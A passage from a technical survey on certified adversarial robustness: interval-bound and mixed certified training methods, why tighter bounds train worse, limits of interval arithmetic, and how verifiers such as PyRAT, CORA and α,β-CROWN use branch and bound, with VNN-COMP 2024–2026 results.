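κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_ver,

where κ starts at 1 and falls during training. The radius ε starts at 0, where L_ver equals the ordinary loss, and gradually rises to its final value. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the original method needed hundreds of passes through the training data for this increase.

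Training is unstable without the gradual increase because intervals widen very quickly in an untrained network. Suppose each neuron has 100 inputs, with weights of average size 0.11, which is typical before training. The interval rule multiplies the radius by 11, and a ReLU whose input range is centred on zero then halves it. Each layer thus widens the intervals by a factor of 5.5, and five layers widen them by a factor of about 5,000. At the full ε, the loss would depend almost entirely on this growth rather than on the image.

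Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule in 2021. They chose the initial weights so that intervals grow at a constant rate, added a regularisation term that controls how many neurons are active, and normalised the values before every ReLU. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) report in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, that later interval-based methods all use these changes.

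### How the loss changes the weights

Mao and colleagues illustrate intervals with the function 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both pixels lie in [−1, 1]. With adjustable weights, it can also show what training does. Let the score difference between the correct class and its only rival be

d = 2 − v·ReLU(w(x₁ + x₂) + b),

with v = w = 1 and b = 0 at the start. The input of the ReLU ranges over [−2, 2], so the neuron is unstable and d lies in [0, 2]. The lower bound is m = 0, and L_ver is 0.69.

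Ordinary training on this image would leave the neuron unchanged, because both pixels are 0, the ReLU outputs 0, and software conventionally sets its slope there to 0. The interval loss depends on the neuron's largest possible output, 2w + b. Since m = 2 − v(2w + b), lowering w, v or b raises m. One gradient step of size 0.1 lowers w and v to 0.9 and b to −0.05, which raises the lower bound on d from 0 to 0.425.

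If training continues in very small steps, it ends at w = 0.2, b = −0.4 and v ≈ 0.45. The ReLU's input then ranges over [−0.8, 0], a fifth of the original width. The neuron is stable because its input is never positive, and d is exactly 2 over the whole perturbation set.

The network may have needed that neuron to classify another image. Suppose an image with both pixels at 1.5 belongs to the rival class. The original weights correctly give d = −1, but the new weights wrongly give about 1.91. Training on both images would pull the weights in opposite directions. An ordinary network can easily classify both unperturbed images correctly, but no network can be robust on both because their perturbation sets overlap.

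Interval training can also lose accuracy when the perturbation sets are far apart. If a later layer subtracts two neurons that both equal x, interval analysis gives a wide range for the result, even though it is always 0. The loss then pushes the two neurons' weights towards zero, although no attack could exploit them.

The resulting loss of accuracy can be large. Mao and colleagues trained networks with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, CNN7, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The PGD-trained network classified 78.7% of unaltered images correctly and withstood attacks on 35.9%. The IBP-trained network withstood attacks on almost as many, 35.5%, but classified only 48.5% of unaltered images correctly. The verifier could certify nearly all the images on which the IBP network withstood attacks, but it certified none of the first ten images for the PGD network within 1,000 seconds each.

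Certified training makes neurons more stable on real networks. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues sampled points in each perturbation set and counted the unstable neurons, meaning those that switched on or off between samples. IBP training left about a third as many as an advanced form of attack-based training. Switching neurons off is not always harmful, since two newer methods switched off more neurons than IBP at this radius and still had better ordinary and certified accuracy.

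### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues found that intervals worked better than DeepZ in training, even though DeepZ certifies many more images on networks trained without a defence. They trained the same convolutional architectures with different bounds and certified each finished network with the bound used to train it. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

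| Bounds used in training | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.3 | SVHN, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN/DeepPoly | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

Intervals gave the best result in every column. On fully connected networks, they were also best on MNIST, but CROWN-IBP was ahead on FashionMNIST, 41.1% to 40.4%. Researchers call this pattern the paradox of certified training.

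hBox is always at least as tight as intervals, so it would certify every image that intervals certify on the best interval-trained network. A perfect search for weights would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with intervals. In practice, gradient descent finds worse weights with hBox, and Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss.

One is discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in a weight can make the loss jump. DeepPoly's bounds jump when it switches between its two lower lines. In the earlier example of ReLU(x + w) + 1, the lower bound drops from 1 to 0.01 as w rises from 0 to 0.01. At w = 0.01, the gradient shows only that increasing w would raise the bound slightly, even though decreasing w by 0.01 would raise it to 1.

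hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w) and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the true result is 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox treats them as independent, and its lower bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons become stable and the bound jumps to 0.

Interval and DeepZ bounds are both continuous, but Jovanović and colleagues argue that DeepZ's are harder to optimize because of their sensitivity, meaning how complicated they are as functions of the weights. They shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ in a fixed direction. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. In DeepZ, the numerator and denominator of the slope u/(u − l) both depend on δ, and each later layer adds up many such fractions and uses the results to compute new slopes. The bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow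 exponentially with depth. For a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons and two ReLU layers between them, the upper bound on the degree is 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

This degree is an upper limit and doesn't show how rough the loss is on a real network. Jovanović and colleagues measured the bounds during training and found that DeepZ's were highly sensitive from early on. They also tested discontinuity more directly by deliberately loosening the interval method. One version widened the interval by 1 on each side before every ReLU and reached 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. Other versions widened it by an amount between 0 and 1 that jumped as the bounds changed, so they were always tighter than the first. With one jump per unit, accuracy was 81.8%, but with 1,000 jumps per unit it fell to 57.0%, averaged over four runs.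 Frequent jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds. The experiment didn't vary sensitivity, so the sensitivity explanation for DeepZ has less support.

Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter methods by systematically combining different upper and lower lines for the ReLU, but none of the modified methods outperformed intervals. Removing a discontinuity usually made the bounds looser or introduced another one.

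### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues smooth the loss and leave the bounds unchanged. They replace the loss at the current weights with its average over many slightly altered copies of the weights, drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that this average is continuous and differentiable, even where the original loss jumps. If the alterations are too small, the bad local optima remain, and if they are too large, the smoothing also flattens the good ones.

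The average can't be computed exactly, so two methods estimate it. The first evaluates the loss at pairs of weight copies altered in opposite directions and moves towards the copy with the lower loss in each pair. It doesn't need the derivative of the bounds, but it is too slow for large networks. The second averages ordinary gradients at two altered copies of the weights and is up to 40 times faster.

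Balauca and colleagues certified all their networks with the same complete verifier, so the paradox can't come from using different bounds for certification. With ordinary gradients, intervals still gave the best certified accuracy on a small three-layer network. With the pairwise method, DeepPoly reached 39.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, compared with 37.7% for ordinary interval training. But at ε = 8/255, it reached only 22.2%, compared with 25.7% for intervals. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the pairwise method started from a PGD-trained network.

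On a five-layer network at ε = 2/255, the two-copy method with DeepPoly certified 54.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 45.4% for IBP and 53.8% for the best method that mixes intervals with attacks. But DeepPoly reached 53.2% without smoothing, so smoothing accounts for only a small part of its lead over IBP. These results suggest that the paradox is mainly a problem at large radii. Training the seven-layer CNN7 with DeepPoly would have taken too much computation.

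### Training with zonotopes

Researchers have also trained networks with zonotope bounds. Wong and Kolter's certified training, for example, uses bounds equal to DeepZ's. In 2020, Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev combined DeepZ with attack-based training and reached a certified accuracy of 60.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best result at the time. Mao and colleagues later reached 56.0% with carefully tuned IBP. DeepZ can therefore be useful in training when it isn't the only source of the loss.

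The zonotope verifier CORA can also train networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), its developers describe a method that propagates a whole batch of zonotopes through the network at once on a graphics processor. This reduces running time, one of the main practical obstacles to zonotope training. The competition scored how many properties each verifier could settle, so its results don't show how accurate CORA-trained networks are.

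### What intervals can and cannot certify

The success of interval training raises the question of whether intervals limit how good a certified network can be. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ and has almost exact interval bounds. For any box of inputs in the region, these bounds differ from the function's true minimum and maximum on that box by at most δ.

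Mirman, Baader and Vechev later proved a limit in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021). Their example has a single input and three data points, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. Perturbation sets around these points do not overlap if their radius is below 1.

A simple network separates the classes perfectly:

f(x) = 1 − |x| = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

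The network's output has the right sign at every point less than 1 away from each data point. But for x in [−r, r], interval analysis allows both ReLUs to equal r at once, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, while the true minimum is 1 − r. Intervals can therefore certify the middle point only up to a radius of 0.5.

The approximation theorem guarantees that a better network exists for any fixed radius below 1. For a radius of 0.99, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 around the middle point and at most −0.01 around the other two. If a network's interval bounds are within 0.005 of the function's true bounds, interval analysis certifies all three points.

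Mirman and colleagues proved that no single ReLU network can do this for every radius below 1. The output of such a network would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. By their main theorem, if a network gives the same output at two such inputs, interval analysis produces bounds that include that output for some interval strictly between them. Here, the bounds for some interval [a, b] inside (−1, 1) include 0. Every perturbation set that contains [a, b] has bounds at least as wide, so certification fails at some radius below 1.

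This limit applies only when the perturbation sets nearly touch, so it may matter little for images of different classes that are further apart. A stronger limit applies to networks with one hidden layer. Suppose such a network outputs exactly 1 or −1 at points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. For any radius α up to 1, interval analysis cannot certify all the points if there are at least 2/α + 5 of them. At a radius of 0.5, this happens with nine points. Some one-hidden-layer networks are robust on such data, but interval analysis cannot prove it.

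Convolutional networks have more layers, so this stronger result doesn't apply to them directly. The approximation theorem doesn't guarantee that the required network is small or that gradient descent can find it. The theorems also don't show how much of the accuracy gap on real images comes from intervals and how much from training.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

The most accurate certified networks now come from methods that combine interval bounds with attacks. The loss on an attacked image is at most the true worst-case loss, and the interval loss is at least as large as it, so a mixture of the two can come closer than either. One such method, MTL-IBP, minimises

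(1 − τ)·L_PGD + τ·L_IBP,

where τ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Another, SABR, first finds a damaging image with PGD and then propagates a small box around it instead of the whole perturbation set. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

These training losses can fall below the true worst case, so a low value doesn't prove an image is robust. The final certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the trained network over the full perturbation set.

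Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the attack part of the loss. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network against attacks. It then trains a second network of the same architecture to match, on attacked images, the class probabilities that the teacher gives on the originals. These probabilities contain more information than a single correct label, for instance that an image of a cat looks somewhat like a dog. An interval loss makes the second network easier to certify. They report the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks. Matching class probabilities gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching the values inside the network.

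### Ordinary and certified accuracy today

Mao and colleagues compared these methods on CNN7, using the same implementation and tuning each method carefully. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in percent. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. Standard training, without any defence, reached 91.3% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on TinyImageNet.

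| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.7 / about 0 | 78.7 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| TAPS | 74.4 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 28.6 / 21.6 |
| STAPS | 77.1 / 64.2 | 51.5 / 35.1 | 30.6 / 22.3 |
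| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |

At ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on IBP by about 8 points in certified accuracy and 11 in ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, all the methods except CROWN-IBP have almost the same certified accuracy, and differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank methods on 10,000 test images. The newer methods have therefore mainly improved ordinary accuracy at this radius.

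Part of the reason is that the newer methods constrain the weights less. Mao and colleagues measured how close each trained network's interval bounds are to the best possible bounds. At small radii, the networks with the loosest interval bounds had the highest certified accuracy, because a stronger verifier could make up for the looseness. This relationship no longer held at large radii.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test images had no certificate on any of six networks trained in different ways. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be about zero. Some images seem to be difficult for all current methods.

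Kaulen and colleagues retuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with an automatic search over many settings, looking for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy rather than a single best result. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR improved on the best earlier results by more than a percentage point in both measures. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP improved both by about two points. The older methods also benefited, with CROWN-IBP gaining nearly six points of ordinary accuracy at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, each of the four methods gave some of the best available trade-offs, and IBP was among the best when ordinary accuracy had priority.

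The search also showed that published accuracies are somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, every method gave worse trade-offs on the CIFAR-10 test set.

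## PyRAT and CORA: zonotope verifiers that split the problem

When DeepZ cannot prove a property, it returns "unknown" and stops. Two current verifiers, PyRAT and CORA, also push zonotopes through the network, but when a proof fails, they split the problem into smaller ones and analyse each. The French research organisation CEA has developed PyRAT, short for Python Reachability Assessment Tool, since 2019. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, can also analyse networks that control a moving system, such as a car that must keep a safe distance.

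### Branch and bound

Branch and bound works through a list of unresolved pieces of the problem. The verifier takes one piece, computes bounds for it, and drops it if the bounds prove the property there. If it finds a counterexample, the property is false and the search ends. Otherwise it splits the piece and adds the parts to the list. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property for the whole problem.

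A verifier can split the problem by halving the interval of one input, such as a pixel. Each half starts from a smaller box, so fewer neurons are unstable, and DeepZ's strips around those that remain unstable are usually thinner.

The other way is to pick an unstable neuron and treat the positive and negative cases of its input separately. In each case the ReLU is stable, so its rule is exact and adds no noise symbol.

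Splitting on neurons can make a verifier complete, because a linear program can settle each of the finitely many combinations of signs. A useful verifier settles most branches long before fixing every sign. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* states that, given unlimited time, PyRAT would always reach a true or false verdict for ReLU networks.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft collision avoidance networks, which have five. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so halving each interval once would produce 2^3072 boxes. PyRAT's developers therefore had to add neuron splitting to compete on images. In their entry in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), they mention only input splitting, for small problems. By 2025, PyRAT also split on the neurons of larger ReLU networks, according to Kaulen and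 colleagues' summary of that year's competition.

### Splitting the two-pixel network

In the two-pixel network, x₉ never exceeds 2, but DeepZ and DeepPoly both give an upper bound of 3. Suppose the verifier has to prove that x₉ is at most 2.5. Since x₉ = ReLU(x₇), it is enough to prove that x₇, which equals x₅ + x₆, is at most 2.5.

Split on the sign of x₃ = x₁ + x₂. If x₃ ≤ 0, then x₅ = 0, and x₇ equals DeepZ's expression for x₆:

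x₇ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄.

This is at most 2, so the verifier can close this case. If x₃ ≥ 0, then x₅ = ε₁ + ε₂ exactly, and

x₇ = 0.5 + 1.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄,

which can still reach 3. The excess comes from x₆, whose strip allows the value 1 when both pixels are 1, although the true value is 0. The verifier has to split this case again, on the sign of x₄ = x₁ − x₂. If x₄ ≥ 0, then x₇ = x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, and if x₄ ≤ 0, then x₇ = x₃ = x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2, which completes the proof.

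Halving the range of the first pixel also works. The table lists the pieces that each search visits.

| Neuron splitting | Bound on x₇ | Input splitting | Bound on x₇ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ ≤ 0 | 2 | x₁ in [−1, 0] | 1.33 |
| x₃ ≥ 0 | 3 | x₁ in [0, 1] | 2.67 |
| x₃ ≥ 0 and x₄ ≥ 0 | 2 | x₁ in [0, 0.5] | 1.8 |
| x₃ ≥ 0 and x₄ ≤ 0 | 2 | x₁ in [0.5, 1] | 2.4 |

Each search ends with three closed pieces, but the results differ if the limit is exactly 2. Neuron splitting still proves that limit with the same three cases. Input splitting never finishes, because some piece always contains the image with both pixels at 1. On a square piece of side δ in that corner, DeepZ's bound is 2 + δ/2, which exceeds 2 however small the piece is. Input splitting therefore needs a gap between the true value and the limit.

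### Constrained zonotopes in PyRAT

A split also restricts the inputs, and a plain zonotope cannot record this. In the case x₃ ≥ 0 and x₄ ≥ 0, x₇ = 2ε₁ cannot be negative, but its range would still be computed as [−2, 2], so the next ReLU would look unstable when it is not.

PyRAT can record the restriction in a constrained zonotope, which is a zonotope with linear conditions on its noise symbols:

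A_k1·ε₁ + … + A_km·ε_m + b_k ≥ 0, for k = 1, …, K.

The conditions apply to all neurons at once. In the example, they are ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 0 and ε₁ − ε₂ ≥ 0. For each unstable ReLU it has not split, PyRAT can also add y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, which reduce DeepZ's parallelogram to the triangle.

To find a neuron's range, PyRAT now has to solve an optimisation problem with constraints. Its developers avoided ordinary solvers, which slow down on large networks and often ignore rounding errors. They use Lagrange multipliers instead. Each condition gets a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0, and PyRAT subtracts λ_k times the condition's left-hand side from the neuron's expression. That left-hand side is never negative at a permitted point, so the subtraction can only lower the value. For a neuron with centre β and weights α_j, the minimum is therefore at least

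β − Σ_k λ_k b_k − Σ_j | α_j − Σ_k λ_k A_kj |.

Setting all multipliers to 0 gives the ordinary zonotope bound. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, and the best ones give the exact minimum over the constrained zonotope. PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent and can therefore stop at any time. For x₇ = 2ε₁, setting both multipliers to 1 cancels every noise symbol and raises the lower bound from −2 to 0.

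The conditions don't make splits unnecessary. With one triangle per neuron, the upper bound on x₇ is still 3, as in the kPoly example.

By default, PyRAT runs interval analysis alongside its other domains and intersects the results. It merges noise symbols when their number exceeds a limit the user can set. It rewrites max pooling with one ReLU for each pair of values, as described for DeepZ. An earlier tool used three ReLUs per pair, which could add three noise symbols instead of one.

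For small networks, PyRAT offers a domain that needs no splits, called a hybrid zonotope. It is unrelated to DiffAI's hybrid zonotopes. Some of its noise symbols can take only the values −1 and 1, so a hybrid zonotope with m such symbols represents a union of up to 2^m constrained zonotopes. It describes every ReLU exactly. A layer of d ReLUs adds 4d ordinary symbols, d two-valued symbols and 3d equations. The problem remains hard because computing a range then requires a mixed-integer solver.

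### How CORA cuts away safe inputs

CORA splits on inputs and neurons at the same time. It pushes the zonotopes of many of the resulting pieces through the network together, with the same kind of batched GPU computation it uses for training.

CORA also tries to shrink a piece before splitting it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' description of this step, which repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs. The step is possible because the output zonotope still contains the pixels' noise symbols, so a condition on the output is also a condition on the pixels.

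The two-pixel network can illustrate the idea. DeepZ's expression for x₇ is

x₇ = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

An unsafe input would need x₇ > 2.5. Since ε₃ and ε₄ are at most 1, this requires ε₁ > 0.5. The symbol ε₁ is the first pixel, so every unsafe input has x₁ > 0.5, and the verifier can discard three quarters of the perturbation set. It then analyses the rest again, with x₁ in [0.5, 1]. The ranges of x₃ and x₄ shrink from [−2, 2] to [−0.5, 2], and the new expression is

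x₇ = 1.6 + 0.4ε₁ + 0.2ε₃ + 0.2ε₄.

This is at most 2.4, so no unsafe input remains. The proof took two passes and no split, whereas plain input splitting needed five passes, including the failed first pass.

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) records that CORA mainly used polynomial zonotopes that year. This domain is more expressive than ordinary zonotopes, since noise symbols can be multiplied together and the shape need not be convex. CORA finished seventh of eight. In 2025 it used ordinary zonotopes with splitting and refinement and finished fourth of seven. Other parts of CORA and the field of competitors also changed, but the simpler domain evidently did not prevent a better ranking.

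### α,β-CROWN

The strongest competitor to both tools is α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It propagates CROWN's linear bounds back to the input on a graphics processor and improves them in three ways.

The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lower lines. CROWN sets each slope to either 0 or 1, but α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to adjust it between these values and raise the final bound. It also adjusts the slopes that determine the ranges of hidden neurons in this way. In the two-pixel network, with lower lines x₅ ≥ a·x₃ and x₆ ≥ a·x₄, the lower bound on x₇ is −2a. Gradient ascent moves a from CROWN's choice of 1 towards 0, where the bound is exact.

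The β stands for Lagrange multipliers that account for splits, like those in PyRAT. After a split on x₃ ≥ 0, the verifier may subtract β·x₃ from an expression it is bounding from below, for any β ≥ 0. In the case x₃ ≥ 0 and x₄ ≥ 0, setting both multipliers to 1 reduces x₇ = x₃ + x₄ to 0, the same bound that PyRAT's formula gives.

The last improvement is cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude part of the relaxation without excluding any point that could be a counterexample. The inequality x₅ + x₆ ≤ x₁ + 1 from the kPoly example is a cutting plane, and adding it would make the splits on x₃ and x₄ unnecessary. α,β-CROWN can also derive cuts from its own search, using a method called BICCOS. Let z₃ and z₄ be 1 if the corresponding neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Once the verifier has proved the property with neuron 3 on and neuron 4 off, any remaining counterexample must satisfy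 z₃ + (1 − z₄) ≤ 1. The verifier can use this inequality in every branch where it has not fixed both neurons.

In 2025 the team added a step called Clip-and-Verify. It removes parts of a piece that the bounds have already proved safe and tightens the ranges of hidden neurons, so it is similar to CORA's refinement. The team reports that this step cut the total time to verify the stability of neural controllers by more than half.

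### How the annual competition works

Teams enter these tools every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which began in 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The tools run on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses either a machine with a graphics processor or one with 64 processor cores.

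A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a missing answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. Speed doesn't affect the score as long as the tool meets the time limit. For each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100, then they add up the scores across benchmarks. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for.

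The table shows overall places and regular-track scores. The maximum was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

| Verifier | Place 2024 | Place 2025 | Score 2025 | Place 2026 | Score 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1,566.9 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 1,228.4 | 3 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 1,430.2 | 4 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 796.4 | 5 | 1,149.5 |
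| CORA | 7 | 4 | 987.2 | 6 | 1,055.5 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, slope optimisation in the style of α,β-CROWN, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor, rather than relying on a single abstract domain. Star sets resemble constrained zonotopes, and verifiers usually bound them with linear programs. In their description of the tool, the developers don't say how much each part contributes.

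The overall scores depend heavily on how many benchmarks a verifier covers and on its errors. CORA solved instances in only 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. On those 13, it scored 1,056 points and PyRAT scored 1,207. The other 606 points of PyRAT's lead came from benchmarks where CORA solved nothing. NeuralSAT, which combines bounds on neurons with the clause learning of logic solvers, finished behind PyRAT because of penalties. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, it solved 963 of 1,080 instances, but the organisers rejected 86 of its other answers, which reduced its score there to zero. Without those 86 answers, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

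### Results on images

Four of the 2026 benchmarks use large image classifiers. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses two residual networks with 17 and 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and TinyImageNet uses a similar one with 3.6 million. VGG-16 is a convolutional network with 138 million parameters and max pooling. The certified-training benchmark uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with an interval loss. Each cell gives proofs followed by counterexamples.

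| Verifier, 2026 | CIFAR-100 (200 instances) | TinyImageNet (200) | VGG-16 (18) | Certified training (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 + 33 | 139 + 38 | 18 + 0 | 27 + 11 |
| Vibecheck | 125 + 33 | 139 + 39 | 16 + 0 | 22 + 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 + 33 | 100 + 36 | 15 + 0 | 16 + 4 |
| PyRAT | 88 + 31 | 75 + 35 | 15 + 0 | 6 + 10 |
| Bright | 89 + 33 | 104 + 36 | not entered | not entered |
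| NNV | 93 + 12 | 80 + 10 | none | 0 + 3 |
| SuperSimple | 0 + 33 | 0 + 35 | none | 0 + 11 |
| CORA | none | none | not entered | none |

CORA entered three of these benchmarks and timed out on every instance. In 2025, its only results on such networks had been counterexamples.

| Verifier, 2025 | CIFAR-100 (200 instances) | TinyImageNet (200) | VGG-16 (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 + 29 | 137 + 38 | 17 + 1 |
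| NeuralSAT | 87 + 25 | 116 + 37 | not entered |
| PyRAT | 61 + 25 | 68 + 35 | 13 + 1 |
| CORA | 0 + 10 | 0 + 5 | not entered |

PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025 and on one with a graphics processor in 2026, and the number of CIFAR-100 instances it proved rose by 27. This is weak evidence that the hardware helped, because α,β-CROWN's number also rose by 27. The competition's instances change from year to year, so the 2026 images may have been easier.

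A high count can also be misleading. In 2025, NNV, a star-set verifier from Vanderbilt University, reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, far more than any other tool. When the organisers allowed counterexamples a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of these proofs turned out to be wrong, and NNV's score on the benchmark dropped from 100 to 0. In 2026, it proved 93.

### Is it the domain or the search?

PyRAT proved 39 fewer CIFAR-100 instances than α,β-CROWN in 2026. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, helps to show how much of this gap comes from zonotopes. It uses the same kinds of linear bounds and split multipliers as α,β-CROWN and also runs on a graphics processor, but it is less developed. It proved 38 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, one more than PyRAT. The comparison is less clear on TinyImageNet, where PyRAT proved 64 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN and Bright proved 35 fewer.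 The choice of bounds might explain the difference of 29 between PyRAT and Bright.

The mathematics also suggests that the domain plays only a modest role. For the same neuron ranges, PyRAT's constrained zonotopes and α,β-CROWN's optimised slopes approach the same limit on precision, that of the linear program with one triangle per neuron. α,β-CROWN can pass that limit with cutting planes, while PyRAT has to split the problem.

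Splitting the problem matters a great deal on these benchmarks. SuperSimple, a baseline tool by Konstantin Kaulen, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then slope optimisation, and never splits. On CIFAR-100 it found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved no instances robust. This is less surprising given that the benchmark excludes every image that plain CROWN could certify, and that SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so it may have run out of time before its slopes were good enough. On a benchmark of smaller convolutional networks that classify malware, it proved 120 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

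The widest gap is between the two zonotope tools. PyRAT proved 88 CIFAR-100 instances and CORA none, so the domain alone cannot explain a tool's ranking. The domain can still affect results through memory use. At 4 bytes per number, the 131 million weights estimated earlier for one layer of ConvSuper take about half a gigabyte. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes, like those in the competition, could hold these weights for fewer than 50 pieces of a split problem at once. This may be one reason for CORA's timeouts, but the competition didn't measure it.

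### How large a network, and at what radius

Verifiers can now handle networks as large as VGG-16. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances in both years, and PyRAT proved 15 in 2026 despite the max pooling layers. The perturbations in this benchmark range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, but Ladner and colleagues don't state the radius or how many instances are of each kind. The results therefore don't show that the network is robust at any useful ε.

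The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet results are more informative about depth, since they cover networks with up to 19 convolutional layers. The competition report gives no ε for them either. The best tools solved 80% and 89% of the instances, but these figures are not verified robustness rates because the benchmarks leave out the images that were easy to certify.

Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each certified-training network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN7 is the seven-layer architecture from the comparison of training methods, and the wide version has more filters per layer.

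| Dataset | ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide CNN7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

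For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these instances based on how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, including 18 on which it had timed out. This makes comparisons between tools uneven, since α,β-CROWN had already solved the other 42. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and PyRAT solved 16.

At a radius of two brightness levels, a verifier can thus certify about two thirds of CIFAR-10 images on a network trained for certification. At eight levels, the share falls to about a third, and a better verifier could add little because few images remain undecided. At two levels, more images remain undecided, so a better verifier could certify more of them. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but if all undecided images were robust, it would reach 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

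## What a certificate guarantees in floating-point arithmetic

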